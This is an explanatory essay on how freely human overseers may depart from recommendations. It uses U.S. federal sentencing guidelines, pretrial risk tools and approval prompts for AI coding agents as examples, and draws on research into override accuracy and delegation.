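# How Much Discretion Human Overseers Should Have to Depart from AI Recommendations

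## Guideline sentencing, AI recommendations and the right to depart

In many institutions that use artificial intelligence (AI), a computer system recommends a decision and a person makes it. A judge looks at a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. A programmer reads a command that a software agent proposes to run, and allows or refuses it. Someone must decide how freely these people may depart from the recommendations, and whether they must explain why when they do. Federal courts in the United States have faced a version of this question since 1987, without AI. A federal judge uses a published manual to calculate a recommended range of months in prison, then imposes a sentence inside or outside that range. Judges sentenced 61,678 people under this system in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process*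 (2026).

Decisions follow much the same sequence in each setting. A guideline or an AI system first gives a *recommendation*, which can be a decision, a range or score-based advice. A person then either follows it or makes a *departure*, which is any decision that differs from the recommendation, in court or elsewhere. An *override* is a departure from an AI recommendation. The *departure rate* is the share of cases that end in a departure. Some institutions require reasons for a departure and some do not.

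A reviewer may later examine the decision. The *standard of review* determines how much that reviewer must defer to the first decision-maker. In *de novo review*, the reviewer decides the question afresh, without deference. In *abuse-of-discretion review*, the reviewer upholds any decision a reasonable decision-maker could have reached. Suppose a judge imposes a 20-month sentence and the appeals judges would have chosen 26 months. The sentence will probably stand under abuse-of-discretion review but may well not under de novo review.

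### How the guidelines produce a range

The U.S. Sentencing Commission, an independent agency inside the judicial branch, writes the federal guidelines. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) sets out the calculation. The judge finds the guideline for the crime of conviction, which supplies a base offense level, and then adds or subtracts levels for particular facts. A drug defendant who bribed a police officer to help the crime along gains two levels, for example. Further adjustments cover the victim, the defendant's role and any obstruction of justice, and a defendant who accepts responsibility gets a reduction. The result is an offense level from 1 to 43. Separately, the judge adds up points for the defendant's past convictions, and the points give a criminal history category from I to VI. Level and category meet in a table of 258 boxes, each holding a range in months.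 Here is a small part of it:

| Offense level | Category II (2–3 points) | Category III (4–6 points) | Category IV (7–9 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 18–24 | 21–27 | 27–33 |
| 15 | 21–27 | **24–30** | 30–37 |
| 16 | 24–30 | 27–33 | 33–41 |
| 17 | 27–33 | 30–37 | 37–46 |

A drug defendant at offense level 15 with five criminal history points falls in category III, which gives a range of 24 to 30 months. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) uses this same example. If the defendant had also bribed an officer, the offense level would rise to 17 and the range to 30 to 37 months. Two more history points instead of the bribe would lead to the same range by raising the criminal history category. The sentencing table also indicates what kind of sentence is recommended. Its lowest zone allows probation with no prison, while level 15 is in the highest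 zone, where the guidelines recommend only imprisonment.

The judge must then consider the circumstances of the offense, the defendant's history, the purposes of punishment and the need to avoid unwarranted differences between similar defendants. The statute requires a sentence "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" for those purposes. Since the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, the judge may, after weighing these factors, choose a sentence outside the range, such as 18 months or 40.

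Federal lawyers have used "departure" more narrowly than the definition above, to mean a sentence outside the range on a ground listed in the Manual. A *variance* is a sentence outside the range that rests instead on the judge's general statutory power. In November 2025 the Commission deleted the departure provisions from the Manual because judges had largely stopped using them in favor of variances. It did not intend to change outcomes, and a fact that once supported a departure can now support a variance. Both count as departures under the broader definition above.

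### Why Congress wanted guidelines

Before 1987 a federal judge could usually choose any sentence up to the maximum Congress had set for the crime, and a parole commission later decided when to release the prisoner. Judges knew that their sentences differed, but it was hard to establish by how much because no two judges sentenced the same defendant.

In 1974 the judges of the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, agreed to a test of how much sentences varied between judges. For *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, Partridge and Eldridge (1974) sent 20 presentence reports to 50 district judges. These were real reports that probation officers had prepared on defendants, with names and places altered. In an extortion case the sentences ranged from 3 years in prison with no fine to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. The disagreement extended beyond one or two outlying judges.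 Of the 45 sentences for this defendant that the researchers could rank, twelve were for 15 years or more and twelve were for 8 years or less. In 16 of the 20 cases the judges disagreed about whether to imprison the defendant at all.

Partridge and Eldridge acknowledged that the judges were sentencing defendants on paper and that parole would have shrunk the gaps between sentences in practice. In the extortion case, the earliest parole dates ranged from one year to six years and eight months. They still thought the results were a reasonably good approximation of what happened in the circuit's courtrooms.

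A later study for the Department of Justice asked 208 federal judges to sentence 16 hypothetical defendants, and they agreed unanimously on prison in only three cases. In one fraud case the average term was 8.5 years and the longest was life. Differences between the cases explained 45 percent of the variation in sentences. Another 21 percent came from some judges being tougher or more lenient overall, and 22 percent from judges being tough on particular things, such as one type of offense or a prior record. Partridge and Eldridge had noticed the same pattern, with almost every judge relatively severe in some cases and relatively lenient in others. Telling the harsh judges to be more lenient would therefore have left much of the disparity in place, and a table that fixes a starting point for each kind of case has a better chance of reducing it.

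Differences of this sort are a form of *noise*, meaning variation in decisions caused by things that should not matter, such as who decides the case. *Interjudge disparity* is the part of this noise that comes from which judge was assigned. A judge who sentences more harshly when tired also adds noise, but Partridge and Eldridge deliberately excluded variation within a single judge from their definition of disparity.

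The Senate Judiciary Committee relied on both studies when it proposed guidelines. In the *Legislative History of the Comprehensive Crime Control Act of 1983*, it traced the disparities to the "unfettered discretion" that the law gave judges and parole authorities. Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in New York who had chaired the subcommittee behind the 1974 experiment, had gone further in a 1973 book. He called the sweeping powers of sentencing judges "terrifying and intolerable" for a society devoted to the rule of law, as Yang (2013) recounts in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime*.

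The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 directs the U.S. Sentencing Commission to avoid unwarranted disparity while keeping enough flexibility for individual sentences when a case has aggravating or mitigating features that the guidelines did not take into account. Congress included the right to depart from the start because nobody can write every relevant fact into a table beforehand.

### How a score becomes a recommendation

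A *pretrial risk assessment* is a score that predicts whether a defendant released before trial will miss court or be rearrested, often with a recommendation to release or detain. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a widely known American example. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) sets out the full scoring rules in a few pages. The PSA uses nine facts about the defendant's age, current charge and past record to produce a score from 1 to 6 for missing court, another from 1 to 6 for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest.

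A 22-year-old arrested for theft might already have another charge pending, one misdemeanor conviction and one missed court date in the past year, with no violence and no time served. On the scale for missing court, the pending charge counts 1 point, the conviction 1 and the recent missed date 2. The total of 4 converts to a score of 4. On the scale for a new arrest, the pending charge counts 3 points, being under 23 counts 2, and the conviction and the missed date count 1 each. The total of 7 converts to a score of 5. The defendant gets only 2 points on the violence scale, too few for a flag. If the defendant had been 23, the new-arrest total would have been 5 and the score 4.

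Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Promoting Success* explains that the PSA provides a score but does not recommend release or detention. The advice comes from a separate grid, drawn up by each locality, that matches scores to conditions of release. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* combines the two scores into a risk level from 1 to 5, much as the sentencing table combines offense and history, and the violence flag moves the defendant up one level. Localities can fill in the grid differently, so the same 22-year-old may get different advice in different counties. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the organization behind the PSA, tries to limit what localities put in the grid. Its *Responsible Use of the PSA* insists that the grid should not include a recommendation of detention, because the law allows detention only after robust due process.

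Other tools produce a probability, and somebody then chooses the threshold at which it counts as high. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, call this choice normative rather than empirical. The threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is judged to be. Let p be the predicted chance of rearrest, a the harm of putting strict conditions on someone who would have stayed out of trouble, and b the harm of a rearrest that strict conditions would have prevented. Strict conditions do less expected harm when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × a, or p > a / (a + b). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. If a preventable rearrest is four times as bad, it falls to 20 percent, and if needless restriction is four times as bad, it rises to 80 percent. A defendant with a 35 percent risk gets strict conditions only under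 the 20 percent threshold.

Whether the PSA counts as AI is debatable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that its weights appear to come from an ordinary statistical regression, rounded to whole numbers, and that most risk instruments in use are of this older kind. These instruments are relevant here because courts have used them on real defendants for years, and researchers have been able to study what judges do with the advice.

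Newer systems recommend actions directly. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, explains that its programming agent, Claude Code, was built to ask the user for approval before running a command or changing a file. Each proposed command is a recommendation, which the user can override by refusing it. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform on which agents prepare and run computing jobs for scientists, has three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes and the user carries them out. At "approve", the default, the agent edits files freely inside the user's project but needs approval before making riskier changes or submitting any job. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation, though the developers have not yet moved any class of action to that level.

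Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of the prompts they see, a departure rate of about 3 percent. The company takes this as a sign that manual review can become a habit, and in 2026 it made automatic checking the default on most of its plans. The figure is hard to interpret on its own, however, because most of the prompts probably concerned harmless, routine commands that an attentive user would also have approved.

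### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The reason for involving a person in sentencing also applies to decisions made with AI. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation, the tool predicts from recorded facts, X. The judge has X and also U, which is *private information*, meaning relevant facts about a case that the person can see and the recommender cannot, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. But the judge's prediction is also subject to ε, the noise introduced by fatigue, a defendant's manner, or anything else vivid that has little bearing on the outcome. A right to depart lets both U and ε affect the decision. Congress faced the same trade-off in 1984, when it wanted less variation between judges but still wanted them to notice relevant facts that the sentencing table left out.

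AI recommendations, like sentencing ranges, also depend on their inputs. A sentencing range is only as sound as the facts behind it, and lawyers can bargain over those facts. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Presentencing, Inter-Judge, and Regional Disparity* describes plea agreements that settled the quantity of drugs or the presence of a gun, some of which kept a case out of the range its real facts called for. Anyone who enters data into a risk tool has similar power over its output. A count of departures won't capture this influence, because the final decision matches the recommendation on paper.

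A sentencing guideline expresses a policy, while many AI outputs are predictions of fact. A judge who thinks 24 months is too long for a certain crime disagrees with the Commission about what the crime deserves, while a judge who thinks a defendant with a high score will turn up for court disagrees about what will happen. Rules on overriding ought to treat these disagreements differently, because only the prediction can turn out false. In practice, policy and prediction are often mixed. The sentencing table uses criminal history partly as a measure of the risk of reoffending, and the local grid that turns PSA scores into advice is entirely policy. Coding agents differ again, because the user is the authority on what the user wanted, whereas a judge applies somebody else's law. The software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It* (2026) cared whether an action matched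 what they had wanted and whether they could undo it.

Sentences also lack an observable right answer. No later event shows that 27 months was correct and 33 was a mistake, so four decades of sentencing data can show whether judges agree with one another but can hardly show whether they were right. Pretrial release decisions can be checked against missed court dates and new arrests, but only for defendants who were released. Researchers call this problem *selective labels*, meaning that an outcome is seen only for cases decided one way. If a judge overrides a recommendation to release and detains someone, nobody will learn whether that person would have come back to court.

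Federal judges also have more independence than hospital or bank employees. No superior can order a judge to follow the guidelines more often or dismiss one who does not, but a hospital or a bank can do both to its staff. Limits that had little effect on judges might therefore strongly constrain employees, and employees may follow bad advice that a judge would have rejected. Review also works differently. A federal judge who departs must state the reasons on the record, but an appeals court reviews the sentence only if the defendant or the prosecutor appeals. Both of them know the sentence and have lawyers. A person turned down for a loan may not know that a recommendation existed, let alone whether an employee followed or overrode it. However, an employer can check any decision without waiting for a complaint.

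Finally, the guidelines are public and change slowly. The Commission normally sends amendments to Congress by May 1, and they take effect in November unless Congress objects. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025) is still dated November 2016, and the 2026 amendments did not change its ranges, so a judge can learn over the years where the table tends to go wrong. AI systems vary a good deal in how open and stable they are. Anyone can check a PSA score by hand, but the company behind COMPAS, another well-known risk tool, has published little about how it works. The maker of a commercial agent can replace the underlying model from one month to the next. A user who has learned when to distrust the old version then has to start again, and the departure rate recorded under that version may be a poor guide to the new one.

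## When a departure makes a decision better

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a justified departure in a 1954 book that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. A researcher's equation gives a 90 percent probability that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight, but the researcher then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible researcher would set the equation aside, because it doesn't account for broken legs. They are too rare to matter in most predictions, but this one will keep the professor at home.

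Meehl was skeptical of clinical judgment. In a 1996 preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he reported that no more than 5 percent of 136 later studies had favored the clinicians. Clinicians can do worse than a formula even though cases like the broken leg do occur, because most of their reasons for departing from it are much weaker.

Suppose the equation predicts a trip to the movies on 1,000 evenings and is right on 900 of them. On 5 of the other 100, the professor has a broken leg, and someone who departs from the equation only on those evenings raises the number of correct predictions to 905. Now suppose the same person also departs on 40 evenings when the professor looks tired, though looking tired has no bearing on the outcome. About 36 correct predictions become wrong and 4 wrong ones become correct, so the total falls to 873, below the 900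 the equation got right alone.

### Telling private information from noise

The person sees both the broken leg and the tired look, neither of which the equation uses. The broken leg is private information and the tired look is noise, but they can feel much the same to the person.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed a way to tell whether a judge's departures from an algorithm make bail decisions better or worse. A judge may depart from the algorithm because of a different policy, such as wanting to release more people than its designers did, so the paper compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, the comparison is with releasing the 80 with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does will have the same rate of missed court dates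 and new arrests. A lower rate means the judge's ranking is better than the algorithm's, and a higher rate means it is worse.

They also trained a second algorithm to imitate judges' release decisions from the recorded facts alone. Judges who outperform the algorithm's imitation of them are probably using something helpful outside the record, and judges who do worse are probably adding noise. The city they studied had both kinds, but judges who added noise were far more common.

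### How selective a person has to be

Even without private information, a person can improve on an AI system by being right in some cases where it is wrong. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula for how often the final decision will be correct when an AI system recommends and a person accepts or rejects:

accuracy with discretion = pH·pAI + pH(1 − pAI)(1 − FAR) + (1 − pH)·pAI·HR

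Here pH is the share of cases the person would get right alone, and pAI is the share the AI gets right. HR, the hit rate, is how often a mistaken person accepts correct advice. FAR, the false alarm rate, is how often a person who was right accepts wrong advice. The first term covers cases where both are right, and assumes that nobody changes their mind after the AI agrees with them. The middle term covers cases where the person is right and rejects wrong advice, and the last covers cases where the person is wrong and accepts correct advice.

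Take a person who is right 70 percent of the time and an AI that is right 80 percent of the time. Both are right in 56 percent of cases. In 14 percent only the person is right, in 24 percent only the AI is right, and in 6 percent both are wrong. Always following the AI gives 80 percent accuracy. Discretion rescues some of the 14 percent and loses some of the 24 percent, so it beats always following only if

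14 × (1 − FAR) > 24 × (1 − HR), or (1 − FAR) / (1 − HR) > 24/14 ≈ 1.7.

For departures to improve accuracy, the person must hold to their own view about 1.7 times as often when they are right as when they are wrong. Someone who holds firm 90 percent of the time when right and 50 percent when wrong just exceeds this ratio, with an accuracy of 80.6 percent.

The requirement rises steeply as AI improves. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, and the person alone is right in 3.5 percent of cases and the AI alone in 28.5 percent, the ratio has to exceed about 8. A person who stands firm 80 percent of the time when they are right must then do so less than 10 percent of the time when they are wrong.

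People in experiments have fallen far short of this. Berger and colleagues reanalyzed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. People whose first judgment was right rejected wrong advice 80 percent of the time, but people whose first judgment was wrong also rejected correct advice 66 percent of the time. The rejection rate for wrong advice was therefore only 1.2 times the rate for correct advice. At these rates, the person in the example above would reach 75 percent accuracy, which is better than working alone but worse than always following the AI. Even if that person never accepted wrong advice, accepting correct advice only 34 percent of the time would limit their accuracy to 78 percent, still below the AI's.

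Berger and colleagues propose a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which the person decides before seeing the AI's answer and a second person breaks the tie if the two disagree. This does not depend on anyone's ability to judge advice. If the second person is also right 70 percent of the time, accuracy in the example rises to 82.6 percent, though 38 percent of cases need a second person. The tree was more accurate than the usual arrangement in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. But it too is less accurate than the AI alone when the AI is much better than the people. With an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, the same two people would lower accuracy to 89 percent.

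### When person and AI draw on the same facts

The formula assumes that the person's errors are independent of the AI's, so that the person is right 70 percent of the time whether the AI is right or wrong. In practice, the errors are rarely fully independent. Two readers of the same blurred scan tend to both misread it, while someone who can examine the patient may be right in just those cases where the scan is misleading. The table holds the person's accuracy at 70 percent and the AI's at 80 percent, and varies only how often both are wrong.

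| Both wrong | Only the person right | Only the AI right | Ratio needed to beat always following |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
| 6% (independent errors) | 14% | 24% | 1.7 |
| 13% | 7% | 17% | 2.4 |
| 20% | 0% | 10% | none is enough |

Private information moves a case toward the top of the table, because it makes the person right where the AI is wrong. But with the AI at 95 percent, the required ratio would drop only from about 8 to 6. Private information helps more by showing the person when to keep to their own judgment. Someone who has seen the plaster cast knows to ignore the equation that evening and can follow it on all the others.

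The ten datasets allow a check without the independence assumption. On average, the AI was right and the person initially wrong in 21 percent of cases, while the person was initially right and the AI wrong in 13 percent. Beating a policy of always following the AI would have required a ratio of about 1.6, but people achieved 1.2.

When a person and an AI rely on the same evidence, the person can also overestimate how much the AI's agreement is worth. Suppose a physician sees a worrying test result and leans toward a diagnosis. The AI suggests the same diagnosis, and the physician becomes much more confident, although the AI relied on the same test. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this correlation neglect and shows mathematically that it can make an informative recommendation harmful. If the overlap between the physician's evidence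 and the AI's is moderate, a weak AI makes the physician's decisions worse and only a strong one improves them. If the overlap is high, it is always better for one of them to decide alone, the physician when the AI is weak and the AI when it is strong.

A departure is more likely to improve a decision when the person and the AI have different evidence. For a rare disease, bedside observation and a search of past records may each give too little confidence to start treatment, but enough when combined. Amin and colleagues still find that the AI alone eventually does better than the person and AI together if it keeps improving and people get no better at using it. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that when the person's and the AI's errors coincide more, the AI must be more accurate and the person's judgment noisier before listening to the AI is sure to help.

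### When the person wants something different

So far the person and the organization have had the same goal. Economists have studied the harder case since the 1970s, when Bengt Holmström analyzed how much freedom an organization should give someone who knows more than it does but has different aims. The organization cannot pay for good decisions, so it can only limit which decisions are allowed. Semenov (2012), in *Delegation to a potentially uninformed agent*, names the two principles that came out of this work. People should have more freedom when they are better informed (the Uncertainty Principle) and when their aims are closer to the organization's (the Ally Principle). Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, showed that if the aims are close enough, the best rule is to let the person choose freely within a single unbroken range.

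To illustrate these principles, suppose the right amount to spend on a client is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. A caseworker can see the right amount but always prefers to spend somewhat more, and the organization knows this. The organization's best rule is to cap spending at $100 minus the extra amount the caseworker prefers. The typical errors below are calculated as the square root of the average squared error.

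| Caseworker prefers to spend | Best cap | Error with full freedom | Error with the cap | Error if everyone gets $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 too much | $90 | $10 | $9 | $29 |
| $30 too much | $70 | $30 | $23 | $29 |
| $50 too much | $50 | $50 | $29 | $29 |

With a $30 disagreement, giving the caseworker full freedom is slightly worse than ignoring them, but freedom under a cap is better than either. Jain and Roy explain why small disagreements do so little harm in this model in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026). The cap restrains the caseworker only in the highest cases, and in all the others their knowledge still shapes the decision. Once the disagreement reaches half the range, the organization does best to ignore the caseworker.

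How much freedom a caseworker should have depends as much on the value of their knowledge as on the size of the disagreement. If every client needed between $40 and $60, a caseworker who wanted to give each one just $10 more than they needed should have no freedom, because the caseworker's knowledge would add too little.

Yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to detain someone, have no range to cap. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, proves that an organization with an algorithm's prediction gains from delegating such a decision only if the person's private information could change the decision and the organization would decide the same way if it had that information. Suppose an organization would detain defendants above a 50 percent risk, a judge would detain above 30 percent, and the algorithm puts a defendant at 40 percent. If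 the judge's information will move that estimate to either 20 or 60 percent, both would release at 20 and detain at 60, so the judge should decide. If it will move the estimate to either 35 or 60 percent, the judge will detain in both cases, although the organization would release at 35. The organization then does better to keep the decision and release, because the algorithm's 40 percent estimate is below its threshold.

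A better-informed person can therefore make worse decisions from the organization's point of view. Suppose the predicted risk is 28 percent. A judge who knows nothing more releases the defendant, as the organization wants. A judge with a clue that raises the risk to 45 percent will detain the defendant, although the organization would still prefer release. Xu concludes that a rule requiring a human decision in every case makes some decisions worse than a fully automatic system would. Xu describes a partly automatic system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where reports of child maltreatment with a high enough score automatically go forward for investigation and a social worker decides on the rest.

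Holmström's principles also need amending when the person may know nothing extra, as with a new employee or one too busy to look closely. Semenov finds that the best rule may then forbid choices in the middle of the range, because an uninformed person would settle there. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar rule for an organization that cannot say which circumstances are likely and wants to limit its worst case. The person may always choose a default, never anything slightly above it, and sometimes from a higher range. For the caseworker whose preferred amount is $50 too high, the default would be about $41 and the next permitted amount at least $59.

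A gap like this is attractive for overrides because a broken leg justifies a large change, while a small upward change may reflect only the person's own preference. However, He and colleagues also need the limits of the higher range to be random, and an institution would struggle to explain to a defendant why a lottery had set the judge's powers.

All of this theory assumes the organization's aims are correct. That is reasonable for a bank, and roughly so for bail where judges must by law consider only the risk of misconduct. But in sentencing, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, judges may also weigh retribution and deterrence. A judge who disagrees with a risk tool's designers about those purposes may be following the law more closely than they are. Applying the Ally Principle therefore requires first deciding whose aims the overseer should share.

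### Reasons for discretion other than average accuracy

An AI system can fail in every case at once, and such a failure may barely show in its annual accuracy. If a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and is right 95 percent of the time, a broken data feed that makes every decision wrong for one day lowers its accuracy for the year only to 94.7 percent, but 1,000 people get a wrong decision that day. Employees who are free to depart from the system's recommendations can refuse absurd ones before anyone has found the fault. There is some evidence that they do. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which workers on a child maltreatment hotline were more likely to override a score when the software had miscalculated it. Still, people used to a reliable system may well accept its output even when it fails. An organization can also protect against these failures without letting individuals depart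 in ordinary cases, by monitoring the overall pattern of recommendations and keeping a way to switch the system off.

Accountability is a more common argument. A human expert can answer for a decision legally and ethically, which an algorithm cannot, and Berger and colleagues mention this among the reasons for keeping people involved. But a right to depart creates real responsibility only when the person has the time and authority to use it. A nurse who has thirty seconds for each recommendation and a manager who frowns on overrides takes the blame for decisions the nurse hardly controls, while the hospital that chose the system may escape it. Blame can also distort the decisions. If employees must answer for their bad overrides but never for bad recommendations they followed, it is safest for them to follow every recommendation.

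The people affected may also have a claim to be heard. In the 1940s the psychologist Gordon Allport objected to reasoning that a young offender has an 80 percent chance of reoffending because 80 percent of offenders from similar homes do. Many defendants would make the same complaint about a risk score and want to tell someone why it does not fit them. A hearing is worth little if the listener cannot change the result. This supports giving overseers a right to depart from recommendations even where departures do not raise accuracy.

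But a judge who sets the 80 percent aside must still predict from something, usually a vaguer memory of other people who seemed similar. Hearings also add noise, because a defendant who speaks well or looks sorry tends to get a more lenient decision than one with the same facts and a worse manner. An institution could instead let people correct the record, then recalculate the score. That would be fairer to people who speak poorly, but it wouldn't help someone whose decisive fact has no place on the form.

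Finally, people who stop making decisions may lose the skill to make them. Berger and colleagues cite research in which people who relied on GPS learned their surroundings more slowly and less accurately, and they report growing concern about similar effects in medicine. In the earlier example, if the person's own accuracy fell from 70 to 60 percent, the ratio needed to beat an 80 percent accurate AI would rise from 1.7 to 2.7. The organization would also have less capable staff to rely on when the system failed.

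But when people practice on real cases, today's patients or defendants get worse decisions whenever the person is less accurate than the AI. Discretion may not preserve the skill either, since someone who sees the recommendation first can skip forming their own view. Asking for the person's judgment before showing the AI's would exercise the skill better. So would regular practice on old cases with known answers, which an organization could provide while still requiring staff to follow the AI in live cases.

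## How binding a recommendation is and how often people depart from it

A recommendation is *mandatory* if the person who receives it must follow it, *presumptive* if the person must follow it unless a recognized reason applies, and *advisory* if the person must consider it but may decide differently. Suppose sentencing guidelines recommend 24 to 30 months for a defendant and the judge thinks 18 months is enough. If the range is mandatory, the judge must still impose a sentence within it. If it is presumptive, the judge needs a recognized reason to go lower, such as a mitigating fact that the guidelines did not take into account. If it is advisory, the judge can impose 18 months after weighing the purposes of punishment.

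Whether a recommendation is formally binding is a poor guide to how often people depart from it. Federal judges departed from the sentencing guidelines in roughly three cases in ten when the guidelines were supposed to bind them, while Claude Code users, who may refuse any command, refuse about 3 percent.

### From binding to advisory guidelines

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Report on the Impact of United States v. Booker on Federal Sentencing* (2006) describes the guidelines as mandatory for nearly twenty years. "Presumptive" is more accurate, because the 1984 Act always allowed some departures. The minimum sentences Congress has set for certain drug and gun crimes are truly mandatory. With few exceptions, a judge cannot go below them, whatever range the guidelines produce.

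The Supreme Court ended the guidelines' binding force in *United States v. Booker* (2005). A jury had convicted Freddie Booker of possessing crack cocaine with intent to distribute it. On the facts the jury found, the guidelines allowed at most 21 years and 10 months. The judge then found that Booker had possessed far more of the drug and had obstructed justice, which raised the bottom of the range to 30 years, and sentenced him to 30 years. The Court held that a binding range could not depend on a judge's findings like these, because defendants have a constitutional right to have a jury decide the facts that raise their maximum sentence. It struck out the provision that made the range binding, rather than keeping the guidelines binding and having juries decide those facts.

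Judges therefore gained their freedom for a reason largely unrelated to whether they sentenced better than the table. *Booker v. United States and Its Place in the History*, an essay critical of the Commission, says that today's Manual still closely resembles the one from January 2005, with narrow ranges that depend almost entirely on the offense. The drafters wrote the Manual as a set of rules, but judges now receive it as advice.

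Judges must still calculate the range correctly before they depart from it, and they have much less freedom in that calculation. The Commission publishes commentary that explains what its guidelines mean, and under a 1993 decision, *Stinson v. United States*, courts must generally accept the explanation. *Beaird v. United States* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerns whether *Stinson* still states the right rule. Kendrick Beaird pleaded guilty to having a gun despite earlier felony convictions. The guidelines recommend a longer sentence if the gun can take a "large capacity magazine", which the commentary defines as one holding more than 15 rounds. Beaird's held 17, which raised the range from 51–63 months to 63–78, and the judge imposed 72. Beaird argues that a 17-round magazine is an ordinary size.

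Appeals courts disagree about how far to defer to the commentary. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Who Gets the Last Word?*, seven circuits follow *Stinson* and five defer only after deciding for themselves that the guideline is genuinely ambiguous. The Supreme Court heard the case in October 2026. Balls & Strikes' *Neil Seems Gorsuch Distressed That No One Wants To Overhaul Criminal Sentencing* (2026) quotes Justice Gorsuch asking whether it was not "a topsy-turvy world where commentary is binding but the guidelines aren't". Chief Justice Roberts thought courts could look at what the Commission meant, since it was only giving advice. Most of the justices seemed reluctant to end the deference, and Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary* reports that some worried about thousands of defendants asking for new sentences. The Court had not ruled by early December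 2026.

The practical answer to Gorsuch's puzzle is that if every judge could define a large magazine differently, the range would no longer be a common starting point, and nobody could tell a departure from a different calculation. For example, Beaird's 72-month sentence is inside the range if the commentary applies. Without the increase, it would be nine months above the range, and the Commission would count it as a departure. Hospitals and banks face the same issue when they let staff reject a risk score but give them no say in what counts as high risk.

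### How often federal judges depart

From 2002 to the middle of 2004, roughly 65 to 72 percent of federal sentences fell within the guideline range each year, and the higher figures came after Congress tightened appeals in 2003. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Post-Kimbrough/Gall Data Report* gives 61.3 percent for the period from *Booker* to December 2007, and 59.2 percent from then to September 2008. By fiscal year 2016 the share was 48.6 percent. After the range stopped being binding, the share soon fell perhaps ten percentage points from its 2004 level, then took a decade to fall by about the same amount again. Many judges had used the sentencing table for their whole careers, which may be why the change was so gradual.

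The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range* compares 66,036 sentences from fiscal year 2025 with their guideline ranges. It found that 51.5 percent were within range, 31.2 percent were variances, and about 17 percent were departures on grounds listed in the Manual. The Commission's *Quarterly Data Report* explains that the agency groups these listed departures with within-range sentences as "Sentences Under the Guidelines Manual". The same data can therefore be cited to show that judges follow the guidelines (68.8 percent) or that they don't (51.5 percent).

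Neither figure shows who wanted the departure. Prosecutors often ask for a sentence below the range, either because the defendant helped them investigate others ("substantial assistance") or because the defendant pleaded guilty quickly under a local program ("early disposition"). They also propose or agree to lower sentences in plea bargains. The table sorts the 2025 sentences by the prosecution's role.

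| Sentence, fiscal year 2025 | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within range | 33,979 | 51.5% |
| Below range, prosecution requested or agreed | 16,636 | 25.2% |
| Below range, prosecution did neither | 12,282 | 18.6% |
| Above range | 3,139 | 4.8% |

More than half of all departures thus had the prosecution's support. Of the 12,282 cases in the third row, judges recorded a prosecution objection in 5,771, which is 8.7 percent of all sentences. In the rest, the prosecution did not object to a defense request, the judge acted without a request, or the form lacked the information.

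A departure can be large even when both sides support it. Malachi Moon Seals pleaded guilty to threatening members of Congress and had a sentencing range of 33 to 41 months. Tymkovich (2026) recounts in *United States v. Moon Seals* that the prosecution, the probation office and the defendant all asked for probation. The judge was more reluctant than any of them but granted the variance "with severe hesitation". Within days, Moon Seals threatened a former federal official.

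Judges' own departures have grown more than the prosecution's since *Booker*. In the first months after the decision, 24.2 percent of sentences fell below the range with the prosecution's backing and 12.8 percent did so without it (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2005). Twenty years later, the first figure was one percentage point higher and the second was almost six points higher. The comparison is rough because changes of method in 2018 limit comparisons with earlier years, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Sourcebook of Federal Sentencing Statistics*.

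The national rate also depends on which types of crime reach the courts. Immigration cases made up 38 percent of the 2025 total, and 69.8 percent of them were within range. Without them, the within-range share falls to 40.3 percent. The share was 29 percent for drug trafficking, the next largest group, 50 percent for firearms and 25 percent for tax crimes. If immigration cases had been a quarter of the total, and judges had sentenced each type of case as they did, the national rate would have been about 48 percent instead of 51.5.

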